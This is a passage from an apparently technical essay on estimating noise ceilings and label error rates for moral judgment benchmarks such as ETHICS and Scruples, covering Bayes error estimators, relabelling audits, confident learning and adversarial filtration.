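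To measure human performance on Dilemmas, Lourie and colleagues collected five extra votes for each pair in the development and test sets. They do not explain how they obtained the figure of 0.490 for Anecdotes, so it is unclear whether it describes individuals or panels.

The Dilemmas results fit a simple model in which every division of opinion is equally common. Under this model, the oracle would match the majority of five people 84.4% of the time and have a cross-entropy of 0.500. BEST's results are almost the same, with a macro F1 of 0.846 and a cross-entropy of 0.498. Macro F1 and accuracy are nearly equal when two answers are equally common. The table shows how often various judges would match under this model, and on a single item that divides people 70 to 30.

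| Comparison | 70–30 item | All divisions equally common |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 58.0% | 66.7% |
| One person with the majority of five others | 63.5% | 71.4% |
| Majority of five with the majority of another five | 72.7% | 78.4% |
| Oracle with one person | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Oracle with the majority of five | 83.7% | 84.4% |

The human baseline of 80.4% is close to the 78.4% that the model predicts for a second panel of five, and far above the 71.4% it predicts for one person. The small size of the panels is therefore enough to explain the gap between people and the ceiling on Dilemmas.

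Researchers commonly use two comparisons as substitutes for a ceiling. In a *leave-one-annotator-out* comparison, they check each person's answer against the majority of the others. In a *split-half* comparison, they divide each item's annotators into two groups and check how often the groups' majorities agree. Both measure how well real people predict other people, so both fall below the oracle's score. Splitting also makes the panels smaller. With ten votes per item, each panel has five, but a benchmark that uses all ten has steadier labels and a higher ceiling than either panel would suggest.

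### Agreement between annotators

Many researchers go further and treat the agreement between two annotators as the limit. For yes/no items, a short calculation shows that it is actually a lower bound. If a share p of people give one answer to an item, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never more than the larger of p and 1 − p, the oracle's chance of matching one person. Let A be the average agreement between two people over all items. The oracle's average match with one person then lies between

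A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With 80% agreement, the ceiling is between 80% and 88.7%. It is 80% if people are unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest, and 88.7% if all items are equally contested. When the labels are majority votes, the ceiling can be higher still.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to show that a model can score higher against annotators than they score against each other. Two simulated annotators labeled items according to the same probabilities, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On 100 new items, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. The model did better because it always gave the more probable answer, whereas each annotator's answers contained random variation.

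Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, made their answers more consistent, and hid from the model one of the two variables that the annotators used. The model still scored higher than the annotators' agreement under a wide range of conditions, but it scored below that agreement when the hidden variable mattered enough. Model scores also tended to be lower when agreement was low, which may explain why so many people mistake agreement for a limit on model performance. Richie and colleagues cite 20 real systems from six papers that had already exceeded annotator agreement.

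Language models can also agree with individual people more than those people agree with each other. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of classified web pages, six people sorted 1,150 documents into categories, with three people sorting each half. Each person agreed more with two language models than with the other people, measured by kappa. So when GPT-4.1 matches the ETHICS labels slightly more often than a human panel does, that alone is not evidence of superhuman judgment or leaked test items.

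Kappa is even less suitable as a ceiling because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each mark 10% of texts as offensive and agree on 88% of all texts, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.33. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four real examples using a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. In each study, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and annotators agreed on more than 85% of texts although alpha was below 0.45. Treating alpha as the limit on accuracy would set that limit at least 40 points too low.

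*Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) simulates annotators to show what a given amount of disagreement means for whichever metric the researchers use. This matters especially for rankings, where the same agreement statistic can result from disagreement about the most important items or about trivial ones.

### Estimating the Bayes error directly

The ceiling for labels that come from one random person is 100% minus the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any judge could reach. Ishida and colleagues estimate the Bayes error for two-answer items without a prior, by averaging the minority's share of the votes. In the earlier five-vote example, the minority share is zero on half the items, 20% on three-tenths and 40% on the remaining fifth. The average is 14%, which gives a ceiling of 86%. For the same labeling rule, the uniform prior gave 78.1%,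 and the fitted prior gives between 82% and 83%.

The direct estimate is too optimistic because it treats every 5–0 vote as perfect consensus. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, by Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), proves that averaged votes never overestimate the Bayes error in expectation. How far they underestimate it depends on how contested the items are:

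| How people divide | True minority share | Average estimate from five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 10% | 9.8% |
| 70 to 30 | 30% | 25.4% |
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 31.3% |

Ushio and colleagues show that the bias is inversely proportional to the number of votes on items with a clear majority, but only to the square root of that number on evenly divided items. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about 50 votes each, they calculate a bias below 0.3 percentage points. An earlier formula by Ishida and colleagues gave an upper limit of 55.7 points. The photographs were an easy case because almost everyone agreed on what they showed. A bias this small is not guaranteed for a moral benchmark with five votes per item and many contested items.

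Ishida and colleagues also found a way to remove the bias, but it requires knowing which answer most of the population favours on each item. The estimator then averages the share of votes for the less popular answer, even when that answer wins among the sampled votes, and the random errors cancel out. But a few votes are least likely to reveal the majority's view on contested items, which are also the main source of the bias.

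The method of Ushio and colleagues also applies when the available votes come from the wrong people or the wrong conditions. It uses *isotonic calibration*, which adjusts the items' vote shares to fit the recorded labels while keeping the items in the same order. Given enough items, this recovers the Bayes error if the distorted shares rank the items in the same order as the true probabilities. Shares that are right only on average can give the wrong Bayes error. Suppose half the items are clearly right and half are clearly wrong, and every item has a vote share of 50%. The shares match the overall frequency of each answer, but they imply a Bayes error of 50% when the true figure is zero.

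Isotonic calibration could in principle use the Indian panel's votes on ETHICS, although the votes can't set a ceiling directly. This requires the panelists and the original annotators to rank the items in the same order, from most clearly acceptable to most clearly wrong. Misread idioms and random variation among only ten voters would disturb that order.

### What a few votes cannot show

Collecting more items does not make up for having few votes on each. For example, suppose three benchmarks each have three votes per yes/no item. On the first, everyone agrees on a third of the items and people split evenly on the rest. On the second, every split of opinion from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally common. On the third, every item divides people 79 to 21. If both answers are equally common overall, all three benchmarks are expected to produce the same pattern of votes, with half of the items unanimous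 and half split 2–1. Yet the oracle would match the majority labels 67%, 81% and 88% of the time, respectively. BEST would fit a uniform prior to all three and report 81%.

Lourie and colleagues found much smaller errors in their simulation with three votes, but that simulation apparently drew its items from a Dirichlet distribution, which is what BEST assumes. They tested the mixed prior separately. A benchmark that combines clear-cut items with real dilemmas, like the first of the three examples, is a harder case and a plausible one for moral questions.

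*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, by Inoshita (2026), shows how much the choice of estimator matters on real data. Inoshita studied GoEmotions, a collection of comments labeled by an average of 3.4 people each for the emotions they express. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a standard classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. Treating the vote shares as the true label probabilities gave a Bayes error of 25.8%, which would leave the classifier room to improve by 13 points. An estimator designed for small samples gave 39.1%, which implies no improvement is possible.

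Inoshita estimated the ceiling from half of each comment's annotators and scored the classifier against the other half, so that chance variation in one small vote would not affect both the ceiling and the score. BEST uses the same votes for both purposes, which causes no bias if its prior is right but makes a wrong prior hard to detect. Inoshita also replaced the single Dirichlet prior with a mixture, so that near-unanimous and divided comments could follow different patterns. The estimated share of the classifier's error that no model could avoid still ranged from 38% to more than 100%, depending on the method. The only conclusion that all the checks supported was that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable.

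More votes per item narrow the range. It was about 10 points wide for GoEmotions with four classes, and about 5 points for another emotion dataset with 8.5 annotators per item. A Scruples story can remain undecided even with more votes than most. In one, the author keeps quiet about a friend who is cheating on his wife. Seven readers blamed the author and eight blamed someone else. With a uniform prior on those two verdicts, the oracle would match the recorded label only 60% of the time.

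### Dependent and misread votes

BEST assumes that people vote independently, but the readers who judged the Scruples stories could see earlier comments. If some were influenced by them, the votes look more unanimous than the readers' private opinions were, and the estimated ceiling is too high. In the extreme case, a 5–0 vote in which four people copied the first contains only one independent judgment. With a uniform prior, the oracle would then match the majority label 75% of the time instead of 98.4%. Counting only direct replies to the story reduces the problem, and the forum's placement of comments below the response form may also help a little.

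BEST also assumes that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdict. This may well be false on a forum, where a story that outrages readers is likely to attract more comments than a dull one. The test stories average 23 votes each, nearly three times the median for the whole collection, so a few popular stories account for much of the voting.

Lourie and colleagues checked by hand the program that extracted the verdicts, and also found that it had missed 22% of the comments asking for more information and 14% of those saying that nobody was in the wrong. Misread comments add random variation to the votes, which lowers the estimated ceiling. The lower figure is an appropriate limit on scores against these labels, because a model cannot predict the program's mistakes, but it overstates how much the forum's readers disagreed.

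The *disagreement deconvolution*, which Gordon, Zhou, Patel, Hashimoto and Bernstein introduced in 2021, separates mistakes from real disagreement by estimating how consistently each annotator answers. Inoshita applied a similar method to datasets of ironic and offensive text. Annotators disagreed more about irony, but they also made more random errors on it, an estimated 26% compared with 15%. After Inoshita removed the estimated noise, the lowest estimates of the Bayes error were almost the same, at 13.9% for irony and 13.7% for offensiveness. Moral benchmarks could use this approach if they published which annotator gave each answer.

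Even a precise ceiling applies only to the people who voted and the answers they could choose from. A model that reflects the views of another community could therefore score well below the 0.707 ceiling for Anecdotes even if it understood every story. Inoshita treats a score above the ceiling as a warning that the estimated ceiling is too low, that the score and the ceiling follow different labeling rules, or that the model has already seen the test labels.

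## Estimating label error by relabelling a sample

ETHICS, like most moral benchmarks, releases only one label per item, so researchers can't estimate its noise ceiling from disagreement among annotators. Finding out how many labels are wrong requires new judgments. Relabelling all 130,000 examples would be expensive, but a random sample can give a usable estimate.

### How to run a relabelling audit

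The sample has to be random, because an auditor who picks out odd-looking items will overestimate the error rate. It should also come from the split whose scores are in question, since Test and Hard Test may have different error rates. If the benchmark uses exact-match scoring, the auditor should sample whole groups, because the ceiling then depends on whether wrong labels cluster within groups. Clustering also makes a sample less informative. If wrong labels always fill whole groups, the 100 labels in 25 groups of four give no more information about the error rate than 25 independent labels would.

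Reviewers should answer each item under the original instructions and without seeing the recorded label, which they might otherwise accept when unsure. At least two people should judge each item separately and then settle their differences, a step called *adjudication*. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller did this with photographs in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, where at least two experts reviewed each image. The experts agreed on 77% of the images, and the whole group discussed the other 23% until they settled on one answer. People probably find it harder to agree on moral questions than on photographs of objects, so a single reviewer's verdicts on a moral benchmark would be weak evidence.

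Adjudication should also separate label errors, which a reviewer can correct, from ambiguity.

The last step is to calculate an interval. If a share p of n sampled labels are wrong, the 95% *Wilson interval* for the error rate in the whole benchmark is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when errors are rare. An auditor who found no errors in the sample would get an interval of zero width, as if the whole benchmark were certain to have none. The table shows Wilson intervals for three sample sizes.

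| Share of sampled labels found wrong | 100 items | 400 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 3.7% | 0 to 1.0% | 0 to 0.4% |
| 5% | 2.2 to 11.2% | 3.3 to 7.6% | 3.8 to 6.5% |
| 19% | 12.5 to 27.8% | 15.5 to 23.1% | 16.7 to 21.5% |

An auditor who finds five errors in 100 items can't tell whether the ceiling is 98% or 89%, and so can't interpret a model's score of 96%.

The interval covers only the luck of the draw, and reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they misjudge a share r of yes/no items, independently of the label errors, and disagree with a share d of the labels. The correction for wrong labels then applies in the same form, and the label error rate is

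e = (d − r) / (1 − 2r)

Suppose reviewers disagree with 19% of the labels. The label error rate is then 15.6% if the reviewers are wrong on 5% of items, and 11.3% if they are wrong on 10%. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on efficient label audits, recommends keeping the randomized design and allowing for expert error when the experts' answers are not definitive.

### The relabelling of ETHICS

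Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, relabeled 100 randomly sampled prompts from each of the three ETHICS tasks named after a moral theory: deontology, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. Both trained as academic philosophers, and they argue that this makes their labels more "expert" than the crowd workers'. They published no intervals, so the table adds them.

| Finding | Share of sample | 95% Wilson interval |
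|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism: new label differs from the recorded one | 19% | 12.5 to 27.8% |
| Utilitarianism: item needs more context | 17% | 10.9 to 25.5% |
| Deontology: item needs more context | 8% | 4.1 to 15.0% |
| Deontology: knowing what is physically impossible is enough | 18% | 11.7 to 26.7% |

The intervals assume that each sample contained 100 items, which for utilitarianism means 100 pairs of scenarios. The reported figure of 19% is consistent with 100 pairs but not with 50, because 19% of 50 is not a whole number. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin do not report whether they worked blind, how they settled differences or which split they sampled, and they give no percentages for virtue ethics.

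If all 19 disagreements were label errors, the ceiling on the utilitarianism task would be 81%, with an interval from 72.2% to 87.5%. That would be far below the scores people now expect language models to get on ETHICS.

There are reasons to take this possibility seriously. Utilitarianism had the weakest filter in ETHICS, since only four of seven workers had to confirm the writer's ranking of a pair. If people divide evenly on a pair, it has a 50% chance of passing this filter, but only a 19% chance of passing one that requires four of five workers. Philosophers are also used to reading short hypothetical cases closely, while crowd workers may hurry. But more care does not always reveal more errors. In the photograph study, experts spent 67 seconds per image and crowd workers spent five, but experts rejected 41.4% of the labels that a program had flagged and crowd workers rejected 42.2%.

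The philosophers may also have answered a different question from the one the workers were given. Hendrycks and colleagues told workers to rank the scenarios by how pleasant each would be for the person in it, from the perspective of a typical person from the United States. A survey of Americans is better evidence about that than a philosopher's opinion. One published example ranks learning about a cancer diagnosis on one's birthday as more pleasant than learning about it on one's wedding day, but this is a guess about how people feel, and moral theory doesn't help much with it. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object to the question itself, because only one version of utilitarianism, hedonism, treats pleasure and pain as all that matters. A reviewer who gave weight to other goods could rank two scenarios differently from the workers without either ranking being a mistake.

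The philosophers' disagreements therefore count as label errors only where careful American readers would side with them.

Ordinary differences of opinion could account for the whole 19%. If Americans split 82 to 18 on every pair, the majority of seven workers would match the majority of all Americans 97.7% of the time, so the noise ceiling would be about 98%. Yet another American who answered honestly would disagree with about 19.5% of the labels. Two people who agreed on their answers in advance would match the labels no better than one person.

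Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin do not say how many of the 17 pairs that lacked context were also among the 19 disagreements. If all of them were, only two pairs would be left as plain label errors, with an interval of 0.6% to 7.0%. If none were, all 19 could be errors. The sample is therefore compatible with a rate of clear label errors from 2% to 19%, even before allowing for sampling error.

Old model scores also make a 19% rate of random label errors unlikely. ALBERT-xxlarge scored 81.9% on the ordinary utilitarianism Test set in 2020. If 19% of the labels were wrong at random, correcting for them would put its true accuracy at 101%. Even an error rate of 12.5%, the lower end of the interval, would put it at 92.5%. That is hard to believe, because RoBERTa-large, a model of the same generation trained the same way, scored 79.5% on the task and ranked winning $100,000 above winning $101,000.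 More likely, the workers' preferences were consistent enough for a fine-tuned model to learn, and some of the philosophers' disagreements were with those preferences. Alternatively, the sample may have included many items from outside the ordinary Test set.

Asking several dozen Americans to rank the 19 disputed pairs under the original instructions would resolve most of this uncertainty. Their votes would show which recorded labels the intended population rejects and which pairs people disagree about.

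The deontology items that depend on physical impossibility have a different fault. Their labels are correct, so they don't lower the ceiling, but a model can answer them without moral judgment. In an invented example, someone refuses to walk a dog because it has flown to the moon, and a model can reject that excuse just by recognising that it is impossible. A model that recognised the impossible cases and guessed on everything else would get 59% of single items right. If those cases were spread evenly, it would get about 12% of the groups of four right, twice the 6.3% expected from guessing alone.

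### Relabelling by people in another country

Hendrycks and colleagues had their ten-person panel in India relabel much more of ETHICS, and the panel's majority verdicts matched 93.9% of the labels on the short commonsense items. The Test set has 3,885 commonsense items, so if about half are short, the margin of error on that figure is about one percentage point.

The 6.1% disagreement is not directly comparable to the philosophers' 19%. The commonsense items passed a stricter filter, and their writers were told to make the wrong acts clearly wrong. Taking the majority vote of ten people also removes most individual differences. If 80% of people hold one view of an item and 20% hold the other, a single person gives the minority answer 20% of the time, but a panel of ten does so only 2% of the time. Most of the panel's mismatches are therefore probably systematic, meaning that the panelists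 shared a misunderstanding or a different moral view, or that the recorded label was wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer two explanations for the result but tested neither. In their discussion, they take it as a sign that cultures disagree somewhat about the right answers. In the appendix, they suggest misread idioms as a cause and attribute only a small fraction of the differences to culture. If misread idioms explain nearly all the mismatches, the labels are right and the ceiling could be close to 100%. The same is true if cultural differences explain them, because the benchmark records the judgments of a different population.

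The panel does provide an upper limit of about 6.1% on the share of short commonsense labels that are wrong, if its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. Every wrong label that the panel judged correctly appears as a mismatch, and the panel's own mistakes add more mismatches. By the same rough count, only a little over 100 items are mismatched. New American workers could relabel them blind, and the Indian panelists could restate each scenario in their own words to reveal any misunderstanding.

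### Noise audits of moral foundations data

Another group of datasets records which moral concerns a text raises, rather than whether an act is wrong. They rely on *moral foundations theory*, which sorts moral intuitions into five types: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built Mformer by fine-tuning five language models on 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. Each model scores a text for one foundation.

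Nguyen and colleagues then tested Mformer on four other datasets. They measured the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen text with a given label receives a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Dataset | How people labeled it | Items tested | Mformer's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundation vignettes | about 30 raters per item | 115 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
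| Moral arguments | two researchers | 320 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Social Chemistry 101 | one worker per item | 29,239 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | similar to Social Chemistry | 11,375 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

Scores were lowest on Social Chemistry and the Moral Integrity Corpus, the two datasets with the least careful labeling, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect considerable label noise in both. Social Chemistry workers labeled the moral foundations alongside several other attributes and received short descriptions and examples instead of training. One worker assigned authority and care to "It's fun to go swimming on a hot day." In the Moral Integrity Corpus, "People should unite and fight against terrorism" lacks the loyalty label.

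These examples show that some labels are wrong, but the AUC does not show how many. If label errors are unrelated to Mformer's scores, they pull the AUC toward 0.5:

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β)(true AUC − 0.5)

Here α is the share of texts with the label that shouldn't have it, and β is the share of texts without the label that should. For noise alone to lower an AUC of 0.85 to 0.73, Mformer's score for fairness on Social Chemistry, α and β would have to add up to about 34%. Other causes probably contributed. The items are short rules of thumb, with a median of 11 words and word fragments, and Mformer had learned from longer texts. Its training data also used a looser standard for labels, because a text counted as showing a foundation if any one of several annotators had marked it. A Social Chemistry worker instead chose the foundations that "best fit", and might leave out a concern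 that the text raised only in passing. The suspicion of noise applies to the foundation labels and doesn't automatically extend to the ratings from very bad to very good that a model predicts when Social Chemistry serves as a benchmark.

Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, looked for noisy labels in three corpora of tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. One of their two measures was *entropy*, which describes how widely the annotators' answers to one text are spread. It is −Σ P log P, where P is each label's share of the answers, and it is zero if everyone chooses the same label. One tweet about a man who died after a police beating received ten labels: two each for harm, cheating, betrayal and "non-moral", and one each for authority and subversion. Its entropy is 1.75, compared with 2.30 if all ten labels had been different.

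The other measure, the *silhouette coefficient*, checks a single judgment against the wording of other texts. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Let a be a text's average distance from other texts with the same label, and b its average distance from the nearest group with a different label. The coefficient is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

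A negative value means the text resembles those with another label more than those with its own.

Mokhberian and colleagues removed the noisiest data by each measure, trained a classifier on 70% of what remained and tested it on the other 30%. For comparison, they also removed the same share of items at random. Removing judgments with low silhouette coefficients improved accuracy on all three corpora. Removing high-entropy texts helped on tweets and slightly on Reddit comments, but not on news. Each news annotator had looked for only one assigned foundation, so many sentences had a single highlight and an entropy of zero, even if the highlight was a mistake. Sentences highlighted for different foundations seemed contested even though nobody had disagreed.

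Mokhberian and colleagues filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which also removed difficult test items. Accuracy would rise even if the classifier stayed the same, so the improvement does not prove that the classifiers learned morality better. The measures also do not separate label error from ambiguity. The tweet about the police beating has high entropy because it raises several moral concerns, and its labels may all be reasonable.

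An auditor could try the silhouette coefficient on ETHICS because, unlike entropy, it needs only one judgment per item. But it would work badly on contrast sets, which ETHICS uses in most of its tasks. In one virtue ethics pair, Eric sees a man running toward an elevator and either holds the door or presses the button to close it. The two sentences are almost identical but describe opposite traits, so correct labels could look like noise.

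### Using models to find wrong labels

Auditors can save work by having a program choose which labels people should check. *Confident learning*, the method that Northcutt and colleagues used on ten test sets, flags labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions.

The auditor trains a model on part of the data and has it assign label probabilities to the remaining items, repeating this with different parts until every item has probabilities. A program then sets a separate threshold for each label, equal to the average probability the model gives that label on items that carry it. If the threshold for "wrong" is 0.80 and the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.85 on an item labeled "acceptable", the program counts that item as a probable error. Separate thresholds help the program catch errors involving labels to which the model tends to give lower probabilities.

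The program uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong in total. It then flags that number of items, starting with those where the recorded label's probability is furthest below that of the most probable alternative. People then check the flagged items. Northcutt and colleagues showed each item to five crowd workers, with the recorded label and the model's suggestion in random order, and treated the recorded label as wrong if fewer than three workers judged it correct. On average, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels.

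Many of the rejected labels were not clear mistakes. Among 25,000 film reviews labeled positive or negative, the program flagged 1,310 and the workers rejected the labels on 725, or 2.9% of the set. A majority of workers chose the opposite label on only 173 of these, or 0.7% of the set, and the other 552 had no majority answer. On a moral benchmark, where disagreement is common, counting every such item as a label error could make the estimated error rate several times too high.

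*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies *item response theory* to the answers of many models. This statistical method from educational testing estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. If strong models miss a question that weaker ones answer correctly, its label is worth checking. In the paper's audit, 81% of flagged items were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones.

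Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned fifteen older benchmarks in mathematics, logic, reading and other skills. They gave each question to several leading language models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the label. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise faulty. They called the results *platinum benchmarks*, on which a perfect score should be possible.

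Vendrow and colleagues found far more faulty questions than wrong answers. Of 3,062 questions, they removed 310 and corrected the answers to only 26. These counts exclude one benchmark of questions about images, which needed a new answer format. If a moral benchmark had a similar mix, relabelling would do little to improve it. Removing the faulty questions would raise the ceiling, but it would also remove many of the cases on which people disagree.

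On most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from label noise. The rest were real failures on simple questions, but researchers had overlooked them because they assumed these errors were noise too. Real failures on ETHICS could be overlooked in the same way if people assumed that every error by a model scoring 96% came from a bad label.

### Why model failures are a biased sample

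Checking only the items where models disagree with the label helps find label errors but is a poor way to estimate how common they are. Suppose 100 of 2,000 yes/no labels are wrong, and a model judges 95% of items correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the label errors. It will disagree with 95 of the wrong labels and 95 of the 1,900 correct ones. An auditor who checks these 190 items will find that half are mislabelled, ten times the true rate of 5%.

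Dividing the 95 errors by all 2,000 items gives 4.75%, which is nearly right in this example. But this estimate depends on the model's mistakes being independent of the label errors. If the model agrees with 60 of the 100 wrong labels, the auditor will find only the other 40 and report an error rate of 2%. Correcting those 40 labels still leaves the model with credit for 60 wrong answers, which raises its score by three percentage points.

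Checking only the items that models get wrong can overstate the rate of label errors and miss many of them. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested image classifiers on 50,000 photographs whose labels people had checked independently. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, but the rate was 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Those images contained only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. One common classifier misclassified about a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those had wrong labels. Checking all of those photographs would therefore have found about 63% of the label errors.

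More accurate models can share more of the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that NASNet, a high-capacity classifier, reproduced the original wrong label on 19.6% of photographs whose labels workers had corrected, compared with 6.5% for the smaller ResNet-18. In the item response theory audit, one model for scoring answers agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, while similar models agreed with 38%. An audit using only that model would have missed most of those errors.

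Consistent mistakes are especially hard to detect with confident learning, because the model learns them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents, warns that a model trained on pervasive errors in one direction will reproduce them with high confidence. If the annotators of a moral benchmark regularly condemned harmless rudeness, for example, a model trained on their labels would learn to condemn it too, and confident learning would flag few of those labels. Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as a lower bound for a similar reason, since they could not detect a faulty question if every model's answer matched the benchmark's.

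An auditor can correct for this by also checking a random sample of the items that the models did not flag. Northcutt and colleagues did this for the same photograph set, and experts found errors in 16% of the unflagged images they reviewed. Since 89% of all images were unflagged, this added about 14 percentage points to the estimated error rate, raising it from 6% to about 20%.

The two samples can also give a more precise estimate than a single random sample of the same total size. Suppose a program flags 100 of 1,000 items, and reviewers find 45 wrong labels among them. They then check a random 150 of the other 900 items and find three more errors, or 2%, which implies 18 errors among all 900. The estimated error rate is (45 + 18) / 1,000, or 6.3%, with an interval of about 5.1% to 9.6%. A simple random sample of 250 items with a similar error rate would take as much work but give a wider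 interval, from about 4.0% to 10.1%.

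## How harder and reworded test items change the score

A model's score depends on which items the test contains as well as on their labels. A benchmark's training and test items usually come from the same pool, so they share writers, subjects and phrasing. New cases often differ in kind from the training items (*distribution shift*), and models usually score lower on them.

Suppose descriptions of wrong acts in a yes/no benchmark tend to include words like "secretly", and these words give away the label on 60% of items. A model that gets 98% of those items and 75% of the others right scores 88.8%. On items written without this pattern, the same model scores 75%. On a test where 60% of the items use these words for harmless acts, such as secretly planning a birthday party, the model might get only 2% of those items and 75% of the others right, for a score of 31.2%.

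ETHICS contains cues of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a simple model that averages numerical representations of a scenario's words and ignores their order. It represents "my brother lied to my boss" and "my boss lied to my brother" identically, yet it scored 62.9% on commonsense morality and 67.9% on utilitarianism, where guessing scores 50%. Some of this accuracy is legitimate, because words like "stole" carry moral information. Other cues, such as a person's name, are irrelevant. In a scenario about advising a woman to be sterilized "to improve the gene pool", BERT-base, a fine-tuned language model, gave a 55% probability that the advice was clearly wrong when the woman was named Lauren and 46% when she was named Ruth.

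### How ETHICS selected its Hard Test

Hendrycks and colleagues used adversarial filtration to reduce the influence of such cues. They trained two small models on 80% of the candidate items and measured each model's *loss* on the other 20%. Loss is a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to the recorded label. They repeated this five times with different splits, so that every item received a loss from both models, then ranked the items by average loss. The items with the highest losses became the Hard Test. In tasks with groups of related items, they ranked whole groups.

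The ordinary Test set is a sample of the items left after the Hard Test was selected, so it is easier than a random sample of the whole pool. Hendrycks and colleagues also used it to choose training settings, which raises scores on it slightly. The gap in scores between the two sets is therefore larger than the drop from a random sample to the Hard Test would be.

The table shows scores on the two tasks in which each answer counts separately. GPT-3 was not fine-tuned, and its prompt contained only a few solved examples.

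| Model | Commonsense, Test | Commonsense, Hard Test | Utilitarianism, Test | Utilitarianism, Hard Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | 62.9% | 44.0% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% | 73.4% | 44.9% |
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3, prompted | 73.3% | 66.0% | 73.7% | 64.8% |

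RoBERTa-large lost 27 points on commonsense morality. The word-averaging model fell below 50% on both tasks. Random label errors can't explain this, because they only pull scores toward 50%. The filter must have selected items on which the usual cues point to the wrong answer.

On utilitarianism, GPT-3 matched BERT-base on the Test items but beat it by almost 20 points on the Hard Test items. On commonsense morality, it had the lowest Test score of the five language models but the highest Hard Test score. GPT-3 had less opportunity to learn the cues in ETHICS items because it had not trained on thousands of them.

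Exact-match scoring makes the drops look larger on the other three tasks. ALBERT-xxlarge fell from 59.9% to 38.2% on justice, a drop of about 22 points. If its errors were independent, its accuracy on single items fell from 88.0% to 78.6%, a drop of about 9 points.

### Label errors in the Hard Test

Adversarial filtration also selects mislabeled items. If a small model classifies a mislabeled item correctly, it assigns the recorded label a low probability, so the item ranks as hard.

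Suppose 5% of a pool of 10,000 items are mislabeled, and the hardest fifth contains 80% of those errors. The hard set then has 400 wrong labels among 2,000 items, an error rate of 20%, while the other 8,000 items have 100, or 1.25%. A perfect judge would score 80% on the hard set and 98.75% on a sample of the rest.

The hardest fifth of items could plausibly contain 80% of the label errors. If 5% of labels are wrong and the small models judge 85% of items correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the label errors, they will disagree with the label on 4.25% of items because the label is wrong and on 14.25% because the models are wrong. All of these items fit into the hardest fifth, which would then contain 85% of the label errors. Guo's audit of photographs found a weaker concentration.

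The additional round of consensus cleaning could have removed many of these errors, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe it only for the ordinary Test set. Hard Test items passed the original agreement filter but apparently did not go through this second check. The cleaning would widen the gap further, because it removed errors from the set that already had fewer.

With the assumed error rates, RoBERTa-large's score of 90.4% on the ordinary commonsense items implies a true accuracy of 91.4%. If the model were equally accurate on the hard items, label errors would reduce its score on them to 74.9%. Label errors would therefore account for about 15 of the 27 points it lost, and the items' greater difficulty for the other 12.

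GPT-3's scores suggest that a label error rate of 20% is somewhat too high for this task. If GPT-3's true accuracy was the same on both sets and its mistakes were unrelated to the label errors, a rate of about 17% on the Hard Test would explain its entire drop in score. A higher rate would mean that its true accuracy was higher on the hard items than on the ordinary ones, which is unlikely. The true rate could be much lower, since the hard items may have been harder for GPT-3 too. Blindly relabelling 400 randomly chosen Hard Test items would be enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 17%.

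Research outside ethics supports the concern about noise. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets of language inference and commonsense questions. They used AFLite, which repeatedly trains simple classifiers on one model's representation of the text and removes the items that most of the classifiers get right. They did this with each of 18 models as the *adversary*, the model that supplies the representation, and scored all 18 on each filtered set.

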